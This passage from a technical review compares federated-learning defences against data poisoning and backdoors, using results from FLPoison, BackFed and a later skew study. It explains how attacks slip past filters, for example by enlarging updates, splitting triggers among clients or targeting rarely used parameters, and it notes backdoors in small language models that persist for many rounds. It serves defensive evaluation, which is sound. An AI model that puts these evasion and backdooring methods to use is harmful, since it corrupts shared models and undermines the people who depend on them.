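| DeepSight | did not run | did not run | did not run | did not run |
| FLAME | 12.3% / 74.6% | 17.7% / 51.6% | 21.4% / 76.0% | 20.3% / 68.9% |
| Bucketing | 75.4% / 47.5% | 68.9% / 32.2% | 52.4% / 64.2% | 55.6% / 57.4% |
| FLTrust | 48.5% / 75.2% | 45.9% / 65.9% | 45.7% / 72.5% | 45.1% / 71.5% |

Non-IID data can also weaken defences that don't use clustering. On MNIST, attack success against Krum and Multi-Krum at least doubled when the data were non-IID. Like most of the clustering defences, both methods favour updates that resemble many others.

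The size of the loss varies considerably, however. On CIFAR-10 with FedOpt, Multi-Krum kept attack success near 8% on both kinds of data and lost only 2.5 points of accuracy. In the same setting, the attack success rate against Auror rose from 17.9% on IID data to 56.7% on non-IID data. A defence that relies on updates alone can therefore withstand this amount of label skew, although Multi-Krum has the advantage of being given an upper limit on the number of attackers.

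The attack success rate against Krum also stayed low on CIFAR-10, but Krum's accuracy fell by 20 to 28 points on non-IID data. Krum applies one client's update per round, and under label skew that client may have few examples of some classes.

FLTrust's results varied little with the data distribution on either dataset, probably because it compares updates with the server's own clean data instead of with one another. However, a mostly correct update can still carry a backdoor, and FLTrust was not a strong defence on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was at least 45% in every setting.

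Bucketing did worst in the benchmark, even on IID data. The benchmark combines it with Krum, which selects a single bucket's average. Karimireddy and colleagues, however, got their good result with the median rule and no attackers.

Zhang and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score:

accuracy under attack / accuracy without an attack + 1 − attack success rate

The best defences score about 1.8 out of a possible 2 on IID data and 1.6 on non-IID data, and the study concludes that almost no robust defence exists for the non-IID case. The ranking needs some care, because very different models can get the same score. A classifier that guesses among ten classes and never gives the attacker's answer scores about 1.1, as does one with full accuracy and a 90% attack success rate.

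### Running costs

Zhang and colleagues timed the defences on MNIST with IID data and FedSGD. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. Auror took 194 times as long, FoolsGold 1,634 times, and DeepSight, which runs tests on random inputs, about 1.7 million times.

These ratios look large partly because plain averaging takes so little time. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.58 seconds per round for FoolsGold and 0.35 for plain averaging on a similarly small model with 30 clients. These timings probably include fixed overhead that both methods share. An extra quarter of a second would hardly matter in a round that lasts minutes, but DeepSight's computing time could be an obstacle.

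### Why the results differ from the original papers

Auror kept attack success below 5% on MNIST in its original tests, compared with 13.4% and 19.1% on IID data in FLPoison. The malicious clients in the original tests mostly held only poisoned data, whereas most of FLPoison's attacks are backdoors that leave more than two thirds of a malicious client's images clean. That probably makes the backdoors harder to detect in the final layer.

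In FoolsGold's original tests, sybils with the same goal flipped labels, and attack success stayed near zero. FLPoison's backdoor attacks include one in which each malicious client plants only part of the trigger. These clients' training data are less similar, so their updates may be less similar too. The attacks that enlarge updates instead exploit FoolsGold's lack of a limit on update length.

The number of attackers could also explain some of the difference, but the benchmark offers little evidence on this. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50 on MNIST, but only for Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and DnC, not for Auror or FoolsGold. Attack success rose for all four defences tested, and FLAME resisted data poisoning best.

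The models and tuning also changed. LeNet-5 is much more accurate than Auror's original digit classifier and has more layers than the classifier in FoolsGold's first demonstration. Auror needs a new gap threshold for each model and dataset.

Zhang and colleagues followed the original settings as closely as they could but had to adapt some. With some defences, the model learned so slowly on non-IID data that it needed a lower learning rate. FoolsGold and DeepSight stopped with errors on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to settings unsuited to the new task. Better tuning might therefore improve several of these scores, though a server in real use could not measure attack success while tuning.

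In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that experimental choices often make a method look stronger than it is. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, which Khan and colleagues consider naturally robust, and 40% used simple attacks. The researchers raise the same concern about the data split, training scheme, number of participating clients and measure of success. When they retested three defences, they found that these choices had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

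Two of these warnings apply less well to data poisoning. Khan and colleagues tested attacks that reduce overall accuracy, and models trained on MNIST may well resist those. But in FLPoison, data poisoning attacks against plain averaging had a higher success rate on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 in all four settings. Simple attacks can also be strong. BadNets, which adds one fixed trigger to training images, had the highest average success rate of the seven attacks on both datasets, at 73.3% and 74.2%.

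Label flipping succeeded only 4.7% of the time on non-IID CIFAR-10 data under FedOpt, averaged over all the defences, so a defence with a low attack success rate in that setting would have achieved very little.

The warning about participation applies to FLPoison itself. Khan and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the first, up to about 100 organisations train a model together, and all of them take part in every round. In the second, training uses thousands or billions of devices, and the server selects a few at a time. FLPoison resembles the first setting, so its results are more informative about training among a group of banks than about training a phone keyboard's model on users' devices.

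### Random participation

Dao and colleagues tested the second case on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and 10% of all clients were malicious. They used the same model (ResNet-18), Dirichlet concentration (0.5) and share of poisoned images (20 in 64) as FLPoison. Another difference from FLPoison was that the attack began only after the model had finished most of its learning.

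Random participation is a problem for FoolsGold if the server compares only the current participants, because FoolsGold is weakest against a lone attacker. With these numbers, 33% of rounds have no attacker, 41% have exactly one and 26% have more, so most attacked rounds have only one. Against a backdoor with a fixed trigger, attack success averaged 86.5% with FoolsGold over the last 30 rounds of the attack, compared with 58.2% for plain averaging.

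The comparison with plain averaging may exaggerate the harm done by FoolsGold, which clearly failed to stop the attack but may not have made it worse. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for methods that use one, and show that a low rate makes a backdoor develop slowly but last longer. The backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack under plain averaging and 30 under FoolsGold, as one would expect if the two methods applied updates at different rates.

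FoolsGold did no better when more attackers acted in the same round. When all the malicious clients acted in one round and enlarged their updates, attack success was 100%. Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client different data, and note that the updates from such clients tend to point in different directions. Limiting the length of every update reduced attack success to zero on CIFAR-10.

### Data divided by writer

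Dao and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer. It has 3,550 clients, 30 of which took part in each round.

With FoolsGold, a model trained from scratch without any attack reached 10.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Although the honest writers' different styles should have suited FoolsGold, their clients were all learning the same characters. Their final-layer updates may have been similar enough for the server to exclude most of them, as in the example with four honest clients. Confirming this would require the weights the server assigned to each client.

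The results for defences that reject whole updates depended heavily on the dataset. The table covers the backdoor with a fixed trigger. "Caught" is the share of malicious updates that the server rejected, and "correct" is the share of rejected updates that were malicious. Both cover only rounds with at least one attacker.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: caught | CIFAR-10: correct | FEMNIST: caught | FEMNIST: correct | FEMNIST: accuracy without attack |
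|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 84.2% | 11.5% | 4.1% | 69.4% | 13.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 93.7% | 58.1% | 73.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 72.5% |

DeepSight caught nearly all the malicious updates on FEMNIST but few on CIFAR-10, where Multi-Krum did much better. However, Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

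FLAME did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10. Rounds with at least one attacker had an average of 1.5 attackers among ten clients, so about 15% of randomly rejected updates would have been malicious. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, and it caught only 11.5% of all malicious updates. Together, these figures imply that it rejected roughly half of the honest updates in those rounds.

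This contrasts sharply with FLPoison, where the average attack success rate against FLAME on non-IID CIFAR-10 data was about 20%. The two tests use the same dataset, model, proportion of poisoned images and concentration. They differ in client participation, the timing of the attack and the mix of attacks, any of which could explain the gap. FLAME's good results with full participation evidently do not hold in every system with the same label skew.

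Rejecting honest clients reduced average accuracy only slightly on FEMNIST. In rounds without attackers, FLAME rejected 39.3% of updates and DeepSight 25.6%, and accuracy fell by 2.2 and 1.1 points respectively. The dataset has thousands of writers, so when some are rejected, others can usually supply examples of the same characters. Average accuracy could still hide poor results for people with unusual handwriting.

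### When the attack itself is faulty

A defence can look better or worse because of the attack used to test it. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on a fragment of the trigger. The attack's designers assumed that all of these clients would take part in the same rounds. When clients took part at random, Dao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time on FEMNIST under plain averaging, without a defence, so any defence would have appeared to stop it.

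The IBA attack uses a trained generator to create its triggers. On CIFAR-10, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for up to 60% of inputs with these triggers before any malicious client had poisoned it, because the triggers exploited features it had learned from honest data. Filtering updates cannot prevent this. Attack success later reached 100% against nearly every defence.

Programming errors have also made some attacks look stronger than they are. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, calculated DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly, which made DeepSight look less effective. Another attack, A3FL, used pixel values that no real image could have, and became much weaker after Dao and colleagues corrected this. A later version of *BackFed* describes how errors in the official code of several attacks inflated their reported performance.

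Newer benchmarks have begun to use more realistic conditions. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), malicious clients join rounds through the same random selection as honest ones and can see honest clients' updates only when a real attacker could.

### Feature skew and quantity skew

FEMNIST combines several kinds of skew, so results on it cannot show which kind causes a defence to fail. In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them separately. They used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. 20% of the clients were malicious, and half of the malicious clients' data was poisoned. The table gives the attack success rates they reported, which I averaged over five backdoor attacks on clothing images.

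| Split | What differs between clients | FLAME | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | Nothing beyond chance | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Dirichlet, concentration 0.3 | Proportions of the classes | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| Two classes per client | Which classes they hold | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Added noise | How noisy the images are | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Quantity skew | Number of images | 11.2% | 17.9% |

Giving each client only two classes did the most harm. FLAME's average for that split includes a 41.7% success rate for Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that changes parameters honest clients rarely use. Dirichlet sampling harmed FLAME much less, so a defence that does well on one kind of label skew may not do well on another.

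Quantity skew had a surprisingly large effect, given that it leaves every client's data with the same distribution. Local training probably explains this. Clients made five passes over their data in batches of 64, so a client with 5,000 images would take 395 steps and one with 50 images would take five. Their updates would differ greatly in length, and the smaller client's update would depend more on chance.

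Feature skew did less harm, but the test was mild. Lyu and colleagues added random noise to the images, with more noise for some clients than for others. Data from hospitals with different scanners, or from people with different handwriting, may differ in more systematic ways.

Lyu and colleagues ran these tests to support their own defence, GeminiGuard, which had the lowest attack success rates. It combines k-means clustering of the updates with a check of how each client's model processes a small set of clean examples. The results for FLAME and FLTrust would be more convincing if researchers without a competing method repeated the tests.

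### Which settings each defence has handled

None of the three comparisons covers very large models. Dao and colleagues limited theirs to 20 million parameters, and the largest model Lyu and colleagues used was ResNet-50, with about 25 million. Dao and colleagues also tested attacks on small language models, using tweets and Reddit comments divided by author. An attack that enlarged its updates succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the backdoor still worked 200 rounds after the attack ended.

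The table below leaves out tests by the defences' own designers. It also leaves out CONTRA, FL-Defender, GShield and DROP, because these comparisons give no results for them. In the two FLPoison columns, a defence succeeds in a setting if it at least halves the attack success rate seen with plain averaging and lowers accuracy by no more than ten points. The other columns cover backdoor attacks. A dash means the comparisons did not test the defence in that setting.

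| Defence | FLPoison, IID | FLPoison, label skew | Label skew with random participation | Divided by writer | Feature or quantity skew alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auror | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 0 of 2; did not run on CIFAR-10 | 0 of 2; did not run on CIFAR-10 | Failed | Failed, even without an attack | – |
| Krum | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Handled a fixed trigger | Handled a fixed trigger; failed on rare inputs used as triggers | – |
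| Multi-Krum | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4, both on CIFAR-10 | Handled a fixed trigger when told the number of attackers | Missed most malicious updates | – |
| SignGuard | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – | – | – |
| DeepSight | 2 of 2; did not run on CIFAR-10 | 0 of 2; did not run on CIFAR-10 | Failed | Caught most fixed-trigger updates | – |
| FLAME | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Failed | Caught about two thirds of fixed-trigger updates, with many false positives | Mostly handled; weaker under quantity skew |
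| Bucketing with Krum | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – | – | – |
| FLTrust (needs clean data) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4, both on MNIST | – | – | Mostly handled feature skew; weaker under quantity skew |
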